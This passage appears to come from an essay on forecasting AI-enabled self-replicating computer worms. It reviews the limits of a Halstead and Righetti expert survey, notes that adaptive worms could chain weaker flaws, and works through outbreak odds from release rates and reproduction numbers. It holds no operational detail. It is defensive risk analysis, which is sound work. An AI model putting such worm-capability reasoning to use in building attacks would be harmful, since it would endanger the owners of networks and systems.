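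Halstead and Righetti acknowledge the study's limits. It had so few participants that one person's answer could shift a median. Many questions concerned hypothetical events, so nobody can score those forecasts, and participants could not discuss their answers. The survey also came before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was much better than earlier models at developing exploits. The median participants had expected AI to reach the level in the scenario between 2029 and 2032, and Halstead and Righetti now think those forecasts look conservative.

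The study excludes worms that change their own code after release, which is a more serious limitation for replicators. Halstead and Righetti say such worms may become dangerous before AI can help ordinary hackers develop elite exploits. An adaptive agent could combine many weaker flaws instead of relying on one powerful one, so the survey's estimates don't cover it.

Expert estimates are most useful for what nobody can measure in advance, such as whether a criminal group would want to release a worm. They can also show which disagreements are worth resolving first. They can't replace measurements of spread, because nobody asked the participants about attempt rates, detection times or reinfection. The risk model represents the whole course of an outbreak with a single damage figure between $1 billion and $150 billion.

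Expert estimates and field measurements can be combined. Suppose experts expected someone to release a single replicator once every two years. If R were 1.4, about 29% of releases would lead to a major outbreak, or one every seven years. If R were 6, about 83% would, or one every two and a half years. Experts could supply the release rate, but someone would have to measure R in the field. Experts could also guess the share of vulnerable hosts until someone had scanned for it, though averaging more guesses wouldn't correct an error that most of them shared.
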